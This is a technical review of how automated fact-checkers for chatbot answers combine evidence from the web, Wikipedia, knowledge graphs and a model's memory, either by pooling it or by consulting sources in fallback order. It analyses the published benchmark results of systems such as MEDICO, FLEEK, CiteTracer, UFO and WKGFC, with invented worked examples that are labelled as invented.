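MEDICO takes a user's question and a chatbot's answer and searches each source separately. In a test, Zhao and colleagues kept five Google snippets, five passages from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 January 2023, and five triples from a part of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities. Templates turn the triples into sentences. Uploaded files would add another five passages, for a pool of up to 20 items.

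Each search ranks only its own results, so ranks from different sources can't be compared. Google's top snippet may be less relevant than the fifth Wikipedia passage. MEDICO reranks the whole pool with a single model, which scores every item on the same scale. The user can choose how many items are passed to the judge.

Suppose the question is who runs Tarnbeck Pumps. The reranker will probably discard the contract clause about the end date. It will probably keep the news report naming Nadia Okoye, along with an old Wikipedia passage and a triple naming Paul Derry, because all three answer the question. Reranking scores relevance rather than truth, so it doesn't remove evidence for being outdated.

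MEDICO can concatenate the remaining items, which keeps their wording, or use the small model Llama3-8B to summarise them based on the question. A summary is shorter and more uniform in style, but it may omit a name or date that the judge needs.

The judge then labels the answer true or false and gives reasons. It has no label for missing evidence, so it must still label the answer true or false when the pool contains nothing useful. MEDICO also judges the answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. This suits short answers, but the chatbot's four claims about Tarnbeck would get a single verdict.

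### What the pool found

The test used 1,000 questions from HaluEval, a 2023 collection that pairs each question with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The questions come from a dataset built on Wikipedia, so the test favours that source. Zhao and colleagues read the retrieved evidence and marked the items that led to the right answer.

| Source | Hit rate at 1 | Hit rate at 3 | Hit rate at 5 | Mean reciprocal rank |
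|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.458 | 0.589 | 0.637 | 0.529 |
| Wikipedia | 0.851 | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.877 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.639 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.657 |
| Pool | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.908 |

Wikipedia's top five results missed the deciding evidence for 91 questions, and the pool's top five missed it for 36, a net reduction of about 60%. Pooling may have found the evidence for more than 55 of the questions Wikipedia missed and lost it for a few others, because the reranker could push a useful Wikipedia passage out of the top five. The hit rate for the first result rose by only 1.6 percentage points, so pooling mainly helps a judge that reads several results.

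If the three sources missed evidence independently, all three would miss it for 0.363 × 0.091 × 0.320 of the questions, or about 11 in 1,000. The pool missed three times as many. Some questions are probably hard for every source, and the reranker may have discarded some deciding evidence.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having different sources, because the pool's top five were the highest-ranked of 15 items, while each single source supplied only five. Some of the improvement may come from searching more widely and ranking the results better. A fairer test would also have retrieved 15 Wikipedia passages and reranked them.

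### Better verdicts, with one exception

Two small models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, then judged the answers. In the table, precision is the share of approved answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers the judge approved. Zhao and colleagues don't define the terms this way, but this reading matches their separate finding that 7.2% of wrong answers passed.

| Evidence | Llama3-8B precision | Recall | F1 | Qwen2-7B precision | Recall | F1 |
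|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 0.632 | 0.607 | 0.459 | 0.601 | 0.521 |
| Web | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.873 | 0.655 | 0.749 |
| Wikipedia | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.937 | 0.764 | 0.842 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.906 | 0.705 | 0.793 |
| Pool, concatenated | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.864 | 0.925 |
| Pool, summarised | 0.931 | 0.972 | 0.951 | 0.990 | 0.808 | 0.890 |

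These figures imply that, with Wikipedia alone, Llama3-8B rejected 145 of the 1,000 right answers and approved about 138 of the 1,000 wrong ones. With the concatenated pool, it rejected 31 right answers and approved about 79 wrong ones, about 61% fewer errors in total. Qwen2-7B's errors fell by about half. Both models did badly without evidence, so memory alone can't explain these results.

Pooling can only correct errors caused by missing evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that judges also make errors when they have complete evidence.

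Summarising the pool made almost no difference to Llama3-8B, but it lowered Qwen2-7B's recall from 0.864 to 0.808. Qwen2-7B rejected 192 right answers instead of 136 and didn't get better at catching wrong ones. The summaries probably left out details that confirmed some of the right answers. Qwen2-7B was the stricter judge, so it would be more likely to reject an answer that the summary no longer confirmed. Concatenation seems safer for a few short passages, which a current model can easily read in full.

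### A separate likelihood for each source

MEDICO also has a version that judges each source separately and then combines the results. Given one source's evidence E, the judge produces a score for "true", s_T, and a score for "false", s_F. MEDICO turns these into the likelihood that the answer is true:

p(true | E) = e^(s_T/τ) / (e^(s_T/τ) + e^(s_F/τ))

The temperature τ controls how decisive the result is, and a higher value moves it towards 0.5. MEDICO calculates one likelihood for each of the four sources and another for the pool. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two outcomes, then combines the five:

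ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁p_web + w₂p_wiki + w₃p_graph + w₄p_files + w₅p_pool

Here ŷ is the final likelihood that the answer is true. Training sets the weights w and the constant b to minimise the loss over examples whose correct label y is known, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

L = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising that version would reward wrong predictions.

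Suppose the chatbot answers that Paul Derry runs Tarnbeck Pumps. Given the news report, the judge scores "true" at 1 and "false" at 3. With τ set to 1, the likelihood of "true" is e¹/(e¹ + e³), or 0.12. The table adds invented likelihoods for the other evidence, along with invented weights.

| Evidence (invented) | Likelihood | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: a report that Okoye has replaced Derry | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
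| Wikipedia: an old passage naming Derry | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Knowledge graph: an undated triple naming Derry | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| User's file: a contract that names no chief executive | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pool: the best items from all four | 0.18 | 4 | 0.72 |

The products add up to 2.95. If b is −4, then z is −1.05 and ŷ is about 0.26, so MEDICO rejects the answer. Averaging the four separate likelihoods would give 0.56, high enough to accept it, because the two outdated sources would outweigh the current one. A judge that reads the pool can identify the news report as newer. But if the reranker had dropped that report and the pool's likelihood had been 0.80, ŷ would have been 0.81 and MEDICO would have accepted the wrong answer.

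Another weakness is that a value like the contract's 0.50 can mean either that the source has no relevant evidence or that it has evidence on both sides. The second case deserves a closer look.

In the test, this version had an F1 of 0.951 with Llama3-8B, the same as the summarised pool. With Qwen2-7B it reached 0.927, compared with 0.925 for the concatenated pool. It takes four judgements instead of one, because the judge assesses the three sources and the pool separately. The separate likelihoods probably add little because the pool already contains the best evidence from each source. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pool is enough, given the extra work. They don't say which examples they used to train the regression, so the small gain may be inflated if these included test questions.

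### Five rounds of correction

When MEDICO rejects an answer, a second model identifies the wrong words and rewrites them. The judge checks the new version, and the cycle can repeat for up to five rounds. To limit unnecessary changes, MEDICO measures how much of the original answer o survives in the revised answer o′:

preservation = max(1 − Lev(o, o′) / Length(o), 0)

Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. MEDICO rejects any revision whose preservation is below a set threshold.

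One answer wrongly gave 1955 as the year the composer Kurt Weill died. Correcting it to 1950 changes one of the sentence's 31 characters, so preservation is 0.97. Another answer wrongly named Subway as a customer of the company Baiada Poultry. The second revision correctly named Pizza Hut but added a description that more than tripled the sentence's length, which lowered preservation to 0. The third gave only the correct name and passed with 0.79. Because preservation is based on characters rather than meaning, replacing one long name with another can lower it more than changing a single digit, even when the new digit makes a true sentence false.

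Before correction, the judge approved 7.2% of the wrong answers. After four rounds with the pooled evidence, it approved 97.9% of Llama3-8B's revisions and 97.3% of Qwen2-7B's. A fifth round changed nothing. Giving Llama3-8B the judge's reasons instead of the evidence lowered the approval rate to 94.1%, but the reasons were about a fifth as long.

MEDICO's own judge decided which revisions passed, so these figures don't show how many answers became correct. When Llama3-8B made corrections using web evidence alone, 94.3% of its revisions passed, although the web search had found the evidence needed to settle only 63.7% of the questions. Llama3-8B may have corrected some of the other answers using information from its training, but the judge probably also approved some revisions that were still wrong.

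Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong revision will pass. If each wrong revision had an independent 7.2% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing within five rounds would be 31%. Real revisions of the same answer aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different. HaluEval includes the right answers, so Zhao and colleagues could have checked every correction against them.

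None of these experiments used uploaded files, and both judge models were small even for 2024. The results show that pooling can help weak judges with questions based on Wikipedia. Other tests have examined harder claims and larger models.

### Adding a model's memory to the pool

*IMRRF* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines Wikipedia passages with Wikidata. GPT-3.5 picks out the names in a claim and follows their links in the graph for up to two steps. GPT-4o then summarises the passages and graph facts together, leaving out anything irrelevant to the claim. It also writes three more pieces of "evidence" from memory, which the judge receives along with the summary.

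One claim is that the Kentucky Department of Corrections has its headquarters along the Kentucky River. A Wikipedia passage places the headquarters in a building in Frankfort but doesn't mention the river, and the judge rejected the claim on that evidence alone. The knowledge graph adds that Frankfort is next to the river, and the judge accepted the claim when it had both sources. Pooling connected the headquarters' town to the river, although a building in a riverside town isn't necessarily on the river.

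The researchers tested parts of the system on 2,962 claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset built on Wikipedia, and 4,000 from HOVER, whose claims require two to four steps of reasoning. The judge was FLAN-T5-XL, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4o. The table gives its accuracy.

| Evidence | FEVEROUS | HOVER, 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 69.1% | 67.6% | 61.5% | 58.7% |
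| Passages and graph | 69.5% | 68.9% | 59.1% | 57.9% |
| Summary of passages | 69.0% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Summary of passages and graph | 70.1% | 73.5% | 62.8% | 60.5% |
| Passages, graph and GPT-4o's memory | 75.0% | 72.2% | 65.7% | 61.0% |
| Summary of passages and graph, with GPT-4o's memory | 75.0% | 74.0% | 66.9% | 63.1% |

Adding graph facts directly to the passages improved accuracy slightly on two sets of claims and reduced it on the other two. When GPT-4o summarised both sources together, the graph improved accuracy on all four sets, by 0.1 to 3.3 points. Selecting evidence therefore seems to matter as much as collecting it. Summaries had made MEDICO's Qwen2-7B judge worse. They may have helped here because GPT-4o writes better summaries than Llama3-8B and the graph results contained more irrelevant facts.

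Adding statements from GPT-4o's memory raised accuracy by a further 0.5 to 4.9 points, but part of this gain may come from a large model supplying the answer to a much smaller one. Statements from a model's memory are also the kind of text that a checker is supposed to verify, so they are a poor substitute for a document.

Li and colleagues examined 50 of GPT-4o's wrong verdicts on each dataset. Invented evidence caused 52% of the errors on HOVER and 22% on FEVEROUS. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a true claim because the summary spelled an actor's name "Alan Leech". From memory, the model identified the actor who played Marcus Agrippa in the television series *Rome* as "Allen Leech", and it treated the two spellings as two different people.

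Invented evidence may cause an even larger share of the errors. The paper attributes another wrong verdict, on whether the Clydebuilt museum was on the south bank of the River Clyde, to insufficient evidence. But GPT-4o had added a false statement that Braehead, where the museum was located, is on the north bank.

### When an extra source makes the verdict worse

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, tested pooling with larger judges, including Llama 3.1 405B. They searched Wikipedia, Google and PubMed (a database of medical research) for each claim and its negation. They kept the sentences from each source that were most similar to the claim, then combined the three selections.

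The table compares the pool with PubMed and Google, using the average accuracy of five judges. Wikipedia was never the best source.

| Claims | PubMed | Google | Pool of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, biomedical research | 60.2% | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| PubHealth, public health | 28.6% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| AVeriTeC, real-world claims | 23.4% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| LIAR, political statements | 20.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |

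Pooling evidence helped on AVeriTeC, made almost no difference on the two medical sets, and lowered accuracy on LIAR with every judge. LIAR has six grades of truth, which partly explains the low scores but not the drop from 39.8% to 29.8%. Accuracy on LIAR fell even with a larger judge, Llama 3.1 405B, which lost 9.5 points there after gaining 13 on AVeriTeC.

In the paper's comparison, pooled evidence beats the best single source in 10 of 20 combinations of judge and dataset. However, the single-source scores it uses for SciFact come from searches without the negated claims, unlike the pooled scores. When both use the same searches, pooled evidence beats the best single source in 8 of 20 combinations.

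The likely problem is that every source contributed to the pool, even when it had nothing useful. PubMed contains little about most political statements, but its sentences still took up part of the judge's evidence. MEDICO's reranker could have dropped them, because it compares items from all the sources. Every source in MEDICO's test also provided deciding evidence for well over half of the questions. Google's advantage on LIAR may also come partly from published fact-checks, since the claims are from PolitiFact, and pooling would have diluted those fact-checks with other material.

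The search method may have weakened the evidence further. One negation printed in the paper changes the claim that low birth weight causes 5% of deaths around birth into the claim that 95% have other causes, which means the same thing. According to the paper's formula, the program also keeps only sentences found by one of the two searches, not both. A sentence that directly addresses a claim will often match its negation too, so this rule could remove some of the best evidence.

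Gong found similarly mixed results when adding Wikidata to web evidence, with GPT-4o as the judge. Balanced accuracy rose by 5.8 points to 85.4% on FEVER. It barely changed on HOVER or on LIAR-New, where the increase of 0.1 points amounts to less than one claim. On AVeriTeC it fell by three points to 69.4%, though with 465 claims the drop could be due to chance.

Small differences like these don't prove that two sources hold the same information, because the judge may be relying on its memory. On HOVER, GPT-4o without any evidence came within 2.8 points of its score with the pool. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) explains that ordinary training can encourage this reliance on memory because the examples always include the necessary evidence, so a model is never penalised for giving the same verdict without it. The paper's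 method adds examples with the evidence removed and penalises the model if it keeps its original verdict.

### Pooling a supplied document with public sources

Adding public sources to a user's document helps a checker verify claims that go beyond the document. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human-written summaries of science articles lost points when the checker could use only the original article. Adding web evidence brought their scores back to about the level of the other datasets, because web search could confirm legitimate background that the articles lacked. Model-written summaries lost fewer points because they stayed closer to the articles.

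Pooling is less suited to finding small departures from the document. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tests a checker on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contain a small planted error. For each claim, the checker joins the first 2,000 characters of the news article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web snippets. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly this combined evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1, and the checker revises the claim if the average rating is above 0.5.

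The checker revised very few summaries. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100, and the score for summaries with planted errors rose from 67 to 69. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen-Plus as the model that extracts claims and makes corrections, the checker changed nothing, although more than half of the summaries contained an error. Averaging the two judges' scores could be partly responsible, because a claim that gets 0.9 from one judge and 0 from the other averages 0.45 and passes.

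Human evaluators reported a larger improvement. On a sample of 50 summaries, their average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. That increase is hard to reconcile with so few revisions. If the checker had changed one summary in ten, the changed summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each.

Xie and Ni don't report results for each source separately, so Wikipedia and the web may have made the judges more accurate or less. The planted errors were small changes, such as a different name, date or quantity, to summaries that had matched their articles. The complete article would usually be enough to catch them, but the checker kept only its first 2,000 characters and filled the space with public sources that might not mention the detail.

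## Does it matter which source is consulted first?

MEDICO pools evidence from every source before the judge reads any of it. The alternative is fallback, in which the checker consults the next source only if the previous one does not settle the claim. Several systems start with a knowledge graph, where a matching triple is precise and easy to look up, then search the broader but noisier web for the remaining claims.

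The order matters because the checker never revisits an early verdict. Suppose a model's output includes the claim that Paul Derry is chief executive of Tarnbeck Pumps, and Wikidata still lists him in that role although Nadia Okoye has replaced him. A checker that starts with Wikidata finds a matching triple, marks the claim as supported and stops before running the web search that would have found the report of Okoye replacing him.

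### What an early verdict gains and loses

In an invented example, a checker that uses only web search judges 910 of 1,000 claims correctly. A second checker looks in a knowledge graph first, and its careful judge reaches a verdict on 600 of the claims from the triples. It gets 582 of these right, compared with 570 for the web-only checker. The second checker sends the other 400 claims to web search and gets 340 right, the same number as the web-only checker. Its total is therefore 922.

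Both checkers treat those 400 claims in the same way, so the gain comes entirely from the claims that the first source decides:

gain = d × (a₁ − a₂)

Here d is the share of claims that the first source decides, and a₁ and a₂ are the accuracy of the first and second sources on those claims. The gain is 0.6 × (0.97 − 0.95) = 0.012, so for every 1,000 claims the checker judges 12 more correctly and avoids 600 web searches.

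The 18 errors the judge made with the graph are now final. If the judge would have got 12 of those claims right using the web, the new checker gets those 12 wrong, but it gets 24 others right that the judge would have got wrong using the web.

The gain can become a loss if the judge decides too soon. Suppose it also decides 200 of the harder claims from thin evidence in the knowledge graph and gets 150 right, when it would have got 170 right using web search.

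| 1,000 claims (invented) | Web alone | Graph first, careful judge | Graph first, hasty judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided from the graph | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| Right among those | 0 | 582 | 732 |
| Left to the web | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Right among those | 910 | 340 | 170 |
| Right in total | 910 | 922 | 902 |
| Graph errors locked in | 0 | 18 | 68 |

Both cases use the same graph. The hasty judge does worse than web search alone because it fails to detect when the triples neither support nor refute a claim.

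### FLEEK's rule for stopping

In *FLEEK*, Fatahi Bayat, Qian and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of this design, built at Apple. FLEEK breaks a text into triples and turns each one into a question whose answer should be the triple's object. The question has to be worded to get the right kind of answer. To check that Taylor Swift was born in 1989, FLEEK generates a question about her year of birth, because a question about when she was born would probably return a full date. The question also includes any condition stated in the sentence, such as "at the age of 14" in a question about which city Swift moved to.

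FLEEK sends each question to a knowledge graph and a web search engine. What it does with the web answers depends on what the graph returns:

- **A single answer** decides the claim. FLEEK marks the claim "strongly supported" if the answer agrees with it and "questionable" if not, and ignores the web.
- **A list of answers, or none,** brings in the web. FLEEK marks the claim "likely supported" if at least one answer supports it and "questionable" otherwise.

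FLEEK thus treats a single answer in the graph as a sign that the relation allows only one, and a missing triple as evidence against the claim. But the number of answers in the graph may differ from the true number. If the graph lists one award for a scientist who has won three, FLEEK will mark a true claim about either of the others as questionable without considering web results. The web step errs in the other direction, because it accepts a claim that one page supports even if four others contradict it.

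In the main test, FLEEK used GPT-3 to check 50 of GPT-3's answers and 50 Wikipedia sentences into which the researchers had inserted wrong names. A claim counted only if FLEEK found it in the text, gave it the right label and cited valid evidence. The F1 scores were 82.0 for the GPT-3 answers and 84.5 for the Wikipedia sentences. Every "strongly supported" label was correct, but FLEEK found only 62% of the "likely supported" claims in the GPT-3 answers and 79% in the Wikipedia sentences.

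This fits the idea that graphs are precise and the web is noisy, though both sets were small and labelled by one person. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues don't report results for the graph or the web alone, so the test can't show whether the order helped. In a sample of 30 wrong decisions, about half of the component errors came from extracting the triples, before FLEEK had consulted any source.

### A thousand FEVER claims, graph first

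*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) compares using web search as a fallback for a knowledge graph with using each source alone. After entity linking, the program collects the DBpedia triples around each name in a claim and keeps the five most relevant. A judge then marks the claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". The program searches the web only if the verdict is "not enough information", using three to five queries written by GPT-4o mini. It collects up to 100 snippets and gives the best five to a second judge.

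One claim was that Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president. The knowledge graph had no evidence that settled this, so the program searched the web and found a news report calling Donald Trump the president-elect. The second judge then refuted the claim.

The main test used 1,000 FEVER claims, each either supported or refuted. The judges were GPT-4o mini, the newer GPT-4.1 mini and DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

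| Evidence | Judge for the graph | Judge for the web | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| Graph alone | GPT-4o mini | – | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Graph alone | DeBERTa | – | 0.882 | 0.620 | 0.714 |
| Web alone | – | GPT-4o mini | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Web alone | – | DeBERTa | 0.913 | 0.878 | 0.895 |
| Graph, then web | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
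| Graph, then web | GPT-4o mini | DeBERTa | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Graph, then web | DeBERTa | GPT-4o mini | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| Graph, then web | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Graph, then web | GPT-4.1 mini | DeBERTa | 0.919 | 0.899 | 0.908 |

In the row without evidence, GPT-4o mini answered from memory.

The graph alone was precise but left many claims undecided. It decided roughly 78% of all claims (recall divided by precision, 0.734/0.944), which is consistent with the paper's report that about 23% of cases went on to the web. Of about 778 claims decided from the graph, about 734 were right and 44 wrong. The complete system with GPT-4o mini in both roles made about 84 errors, so roughly half of its errors were already final before the web search began. These figures are estimates, because the published scores probably average the results for true and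 false claims.

DeBERTa behaved like the hasty judge in the invented example. It decided about 70% of the claims from the knowledge graph and got around 83 of them wrong. Consulting the graph first lowered the F1 score to 0.859, five points below web search alone.

With GPT-4o mini in both roles, the graph improved on the web alone by less than a point, or about eight claims. Whether that gain could be chance depends on how many claims only one of the two systems got right. If there were 60 such claims, the standard error of the difference would be √60, or about 7.7 claims, which is about as large as the gain.

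Using DeBERTa as the second judge raised the gain to about 18 claims, more than twice that standard error. But this was the best of the four combinations of GPT-4o mini and DeBERTa, so some of the gain may be due to luck. DeBERTa was also the weaker judge when both models used the web alone. With GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge, using DeBERTa for the web lowered the F1 score from 0.931 to 0.908. Using a different second judge doesn't seem to improve results reliably.

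Even the small gain may depend on FEVER. Along with its triples, DBpedia stores a summary of each subject, taken from the opening of the Wikipedia article. The program can retrieve this summary as if it were a triple, and it used one to confirm a description of the television series *Black Mirror*. FEVER's annotators had used the same opening sections, so the first source contained much of the text on which the test claims were based. Such overlap is unlikely when the program checks a chatbot's answer about a pump manufacturer.

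The system did less well on two other datasets. On FactKG, its F1 score was 0.774, even though those claims are based on DBpedia. This is probably because the program looks only one step from each name, and many of the claims need two or more. On FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to fool automatic checkers, its accuracy was 73.2%. An earlier system that used only a knowledge graph had reached 73.3%.

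### When the last source has to decide

Accuracy on FEVER fell from 0.931 to 0.702 when the test also included claims labelled "not enough information". This drop was almost inevitable because the instructions for the web stage require the language model to choose between "supported" and "refuted", even if none of the snippets settles the claim. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no proper way to report missing evidence.

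If a third of the claims had that label and the system was still right on 93.1% of the others, it was right on only about 24% of the unsettled ones.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct verdicts, because the web may settle a claim that Wikipedia leaves open. The researchers sampled 150 such claims for which their system had found evidence, and at least one of two human annotators considered the evidence sufficient for over 70% of them. This standard is generous because the other annotator could disagree, and the sample left out claims for which the system found no evidence. The result shows that some FEVER labels are too narrow, but it doesn't justify forcing a verdict on every claim.

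In a fallback system, the verdict "not enough information" is most important at the last source, because no later search can correct a guess. At earlier sources, the same verdict only leads to another search.

### Stopping only on a match

Li, Lin and Ma (2026) use a more cautious rule in *Source or It Didn't Happen* to detect invented references in scientific papers. Their checker, CiteTracer, has four stages, ordered from the least resource-intensive to the most general. It looks in a store of known references, follows any links in the citation, queries eight academic databases and finally searches the web. After each stage it assesses all the evidence collected so far, and it stops early only if it classifies the reference as real.

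An early failure to find the paper, or a mismatch such as a database record with a different year, is therefore provisional because a later source may have a better record, but a wrong acceptance is final.

In a test with 2,450 references, CiteTracer accepted two of the 1,156 that contained a planted error. It wrongly classed 34 of the 1,023 correct references as hallucinated and another 24 as uncertain. In a second test, with 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated, it flagged 929 and marked the other 28 as uncertain. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed either the academic databases or the web search, so the later stages were useful.

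The rule works well for references because an invented one is unlikely to match a real record on title, authors, venue and year. It would be less safe for claims about the present. The old triple naming Derry exactly matches the false claim, so a checker that stops on a match would accept it. A better rule for general claims might be to stop early for facts that don't change, such as a birthplace, but always look for a recent source on who holds an office.

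### The useful sources depend on the task

UFO (Huang, Dou and colleagues, 2024) can try its four sources in different orders. The sources are evidence written by people, reference documents, web search results and a language model's own knowledge. UFO turns each fact in a text into a question and an answer, then goes through the sources in order until one of them answers the question. It gives the fact a score of 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. As in FLEEK, the first usable answer is final, even if it is wrong.

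The researchers tested which sources best distinguished between language models. They had six models answer 200 prompts from each of six datasets, and UFO scored the answers. For each pair of models, they repeatedly drew random samples of the scores and compared the averages. They summarised the results with the proportion of ties, which is how often the two averages are too close to separate, and the minority rate, which is how often a sample reverses the usual ranking.

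Suppose model A is clearly ahead in 850 of 1,000 samples, model B is clearly ahead in 50, and the remaining 100 are too close to call. The proportion of ties is then 0.10 and the minority rate is 0.05. Requiring a larger gap before declaring a winner lowers the minority rate but produces more ties, so the researchers plot the two rates against each other. Sources distinguish the models better when both rates are lower.

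The best sources differed from task to task:

| Task | Effect of adding sources to web search and model knowledge |
|---|---|
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Human-written evidence helped considerably |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | Reference documents made the scores less useful |
| Writing about news events | Human-written evidence and reference documents both made the scores less useful |
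| Questions from search-engine users (MS MARCO) | Both kinds of evidence helped |

The news result is surprising because the human-written summaries and articles were about the same events. Huang and colleagues explain that these texts contained too few specific details, whereas a web search could look for each detail separately. If an article mentions a fact only vaguely, UFO may also never reach a source that gives it exactly.

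Whether UFO checked the human-written answers or the reference documents first made no significant difference on MS MARCO. The two sources probably agreed on most facts, so the verdict was the same whichever came first. This is limited evidence that order doesn't matter, because web search and model knowledge always came last. The researchers never tried putting the web first when better evidence was available.

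The measure also has a serious limitation, because it shows only whether scores separate the models consistently, not whether the verdicts are right. A checker that reliably scored longer answers higher could do well on it. UFO's scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.30 with those of two other checkers, FActScore and FacTool. On TruthfulQA, UFO with all four sources ranked the small open model Vicuna-13b first and ChatGPT third, while FacTool, which relies on web search, put ChatGPT first.

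*Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models Using Multiple Plug-and-Play Fact Sources* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that lets users choose the sources, change their order and add their own. This flexibility is useful if the user knows which source suits the task. For example, a hospital could put patient records first, and a newsroom could start with the web. This version showed "moderate consistency" with human annotations.

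### Letting a model choose the next source

A chatbot's answer may contain a birthplace, a recent appointment and a contract date, so no single order suits all its claims. Gong's system, WKGFC, always starts with the part of Wikidata closest to the claim. A language model acting as an agent then decides whether to give a verdict, extend the graph search by one step or search the web for whatever is missing. WKGFC converts useful web passages into triples and adds them to the graph evidence, but treats the original graph facts as more precise.

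After each attempt, the agent reviews what went wrong, such as stopping too soon or repeating a search. An optimisation program rewrites the agent's instructions to favour correct verdicts, sufficient evidence and fewer unnecessary searches. This tuning used 150 claims from FEVER and HOVER that were not in the test. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the complete system and of versions with parts removed.

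| Version | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3% | 56.3% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Web only | 79.6% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Graph and web merged, no agent | 85.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Graph only, tuned agent | 76.5% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| Graph and web, untuned agent | 89.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Graph and web, tuned agent | 91.9% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

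The tuned agent scored 6.5 points higher than simple merging on FEVER and 1.8 to 3.8 points higher on the other datasets. However, tuning did not make up for missing sources. When the agent could search only the knowledge graph, it scored below the plain web version on all four datasets.

On AVeriTeC, simple merging had scored three points lower than the web alone. The untuned agent recovered about half of that loss, and the tuned agent scored 0.8 points higher than the web alone. Only about a quarter of the claims are true, and each of these scores has a standard error of around 2.3 points. The agent may have prevented the graph from lowering accuracy, but there is no good evidence that the graph improved it.

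The paper also reports two different scores for the complete WKGFC system on two of the datasets. Its main comparison gives 72.8% on HOVER and 81.3% on LIAR-New, while the comparison of versions gives 69.8% and 70.8%. The scores for FEVER and AVeriTeC are the same in both comparisons. On LIAR-New, FIRE, a rival system that searches text repeatedly, scored 72.8%, so WKGFC either beats it by 8.5 points or trails it by 2, depending on which score is used.

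An agent can also stop too soon. On FEVER, 64.8% of WKGFC's errors were verdicts it reached from the first graph results without searching further. WKGFC was 91.9% accurate on 1,332 claims, so these early verdicts account for about 70 errors, or 5% of all claims. The estimate for Kolli and colleagues' fixed order was similar, at about 4%, so letting the agent choose doesn't seem to have solved the problem.

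The opposite problem was more common on harder claims. The agent had used all its permitted steps in 74.1% of its errors on HOVER and 72.5% on AVeriTeC. WKGFC then requires the agent to give a verdict from whatever evidence it has, so these claims needed a third verdict too.

*Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, an agent that checks whether a knowledge-graph triple is true. SHARP first writes a plan based on similar examples. It can then look up definitions in Wikidata, find neighbouring facts, search for a path between two entities, consult Wikipedia or search the web.

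The tests used triples from two knowledge graphs, half of them true and half with one entity replaced by another of the same type. The researchers hid the triple being checked from the graph search so that the agent couldn't just look up the answer.

| Version of SHARP | FB15K-237 | Wikidata5M |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Without the graph | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Without Wikipedia and the web | 75.7% | 80.5% |
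| Without the planning step | 77.9% | 79.1% |

Both kinds of source were useful, and so was planning which to consult. SHARP also did better than a version that searched the same sources once and judged all the results together. But SHARP could take up to ten steps and use more computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the order.

The agent often consulted sources in an order much like a fixed fallback sequence. After finding neighbouring facts in the graph, it went to Wikipedia 60% of the time. After a web search, it gave its verdict 77% of the time. This pattern came partly from 200 hand-corrected examples of how to check a triple, which the researchers had supplied.

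Other designers prefer to start with the broad source. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent instructed to begin with a web search, add academic search engines for claims about research, and run code when a calculation can settle the claim. This order gives up the early verdict that a graph can provide with little computation, but it would be more likely to find the news about Okoye.

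### What each extra source costs

Fallback can save a lot of money. If the first source costs c₁ per claim, the second costs c₂, and the first decides a share d of the claims, the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + (1 − d) × c₂

Suppose a graph lookup costs $0.001 and a web search costs $0.010, including the judge. If 23% of claims still need the web after the graph is consulted, as in Kolli and colleagues' test, the average cost is $0.0033 per claim. Using the web alone would cost $0.010, and pooling both sources would cost $0.011.

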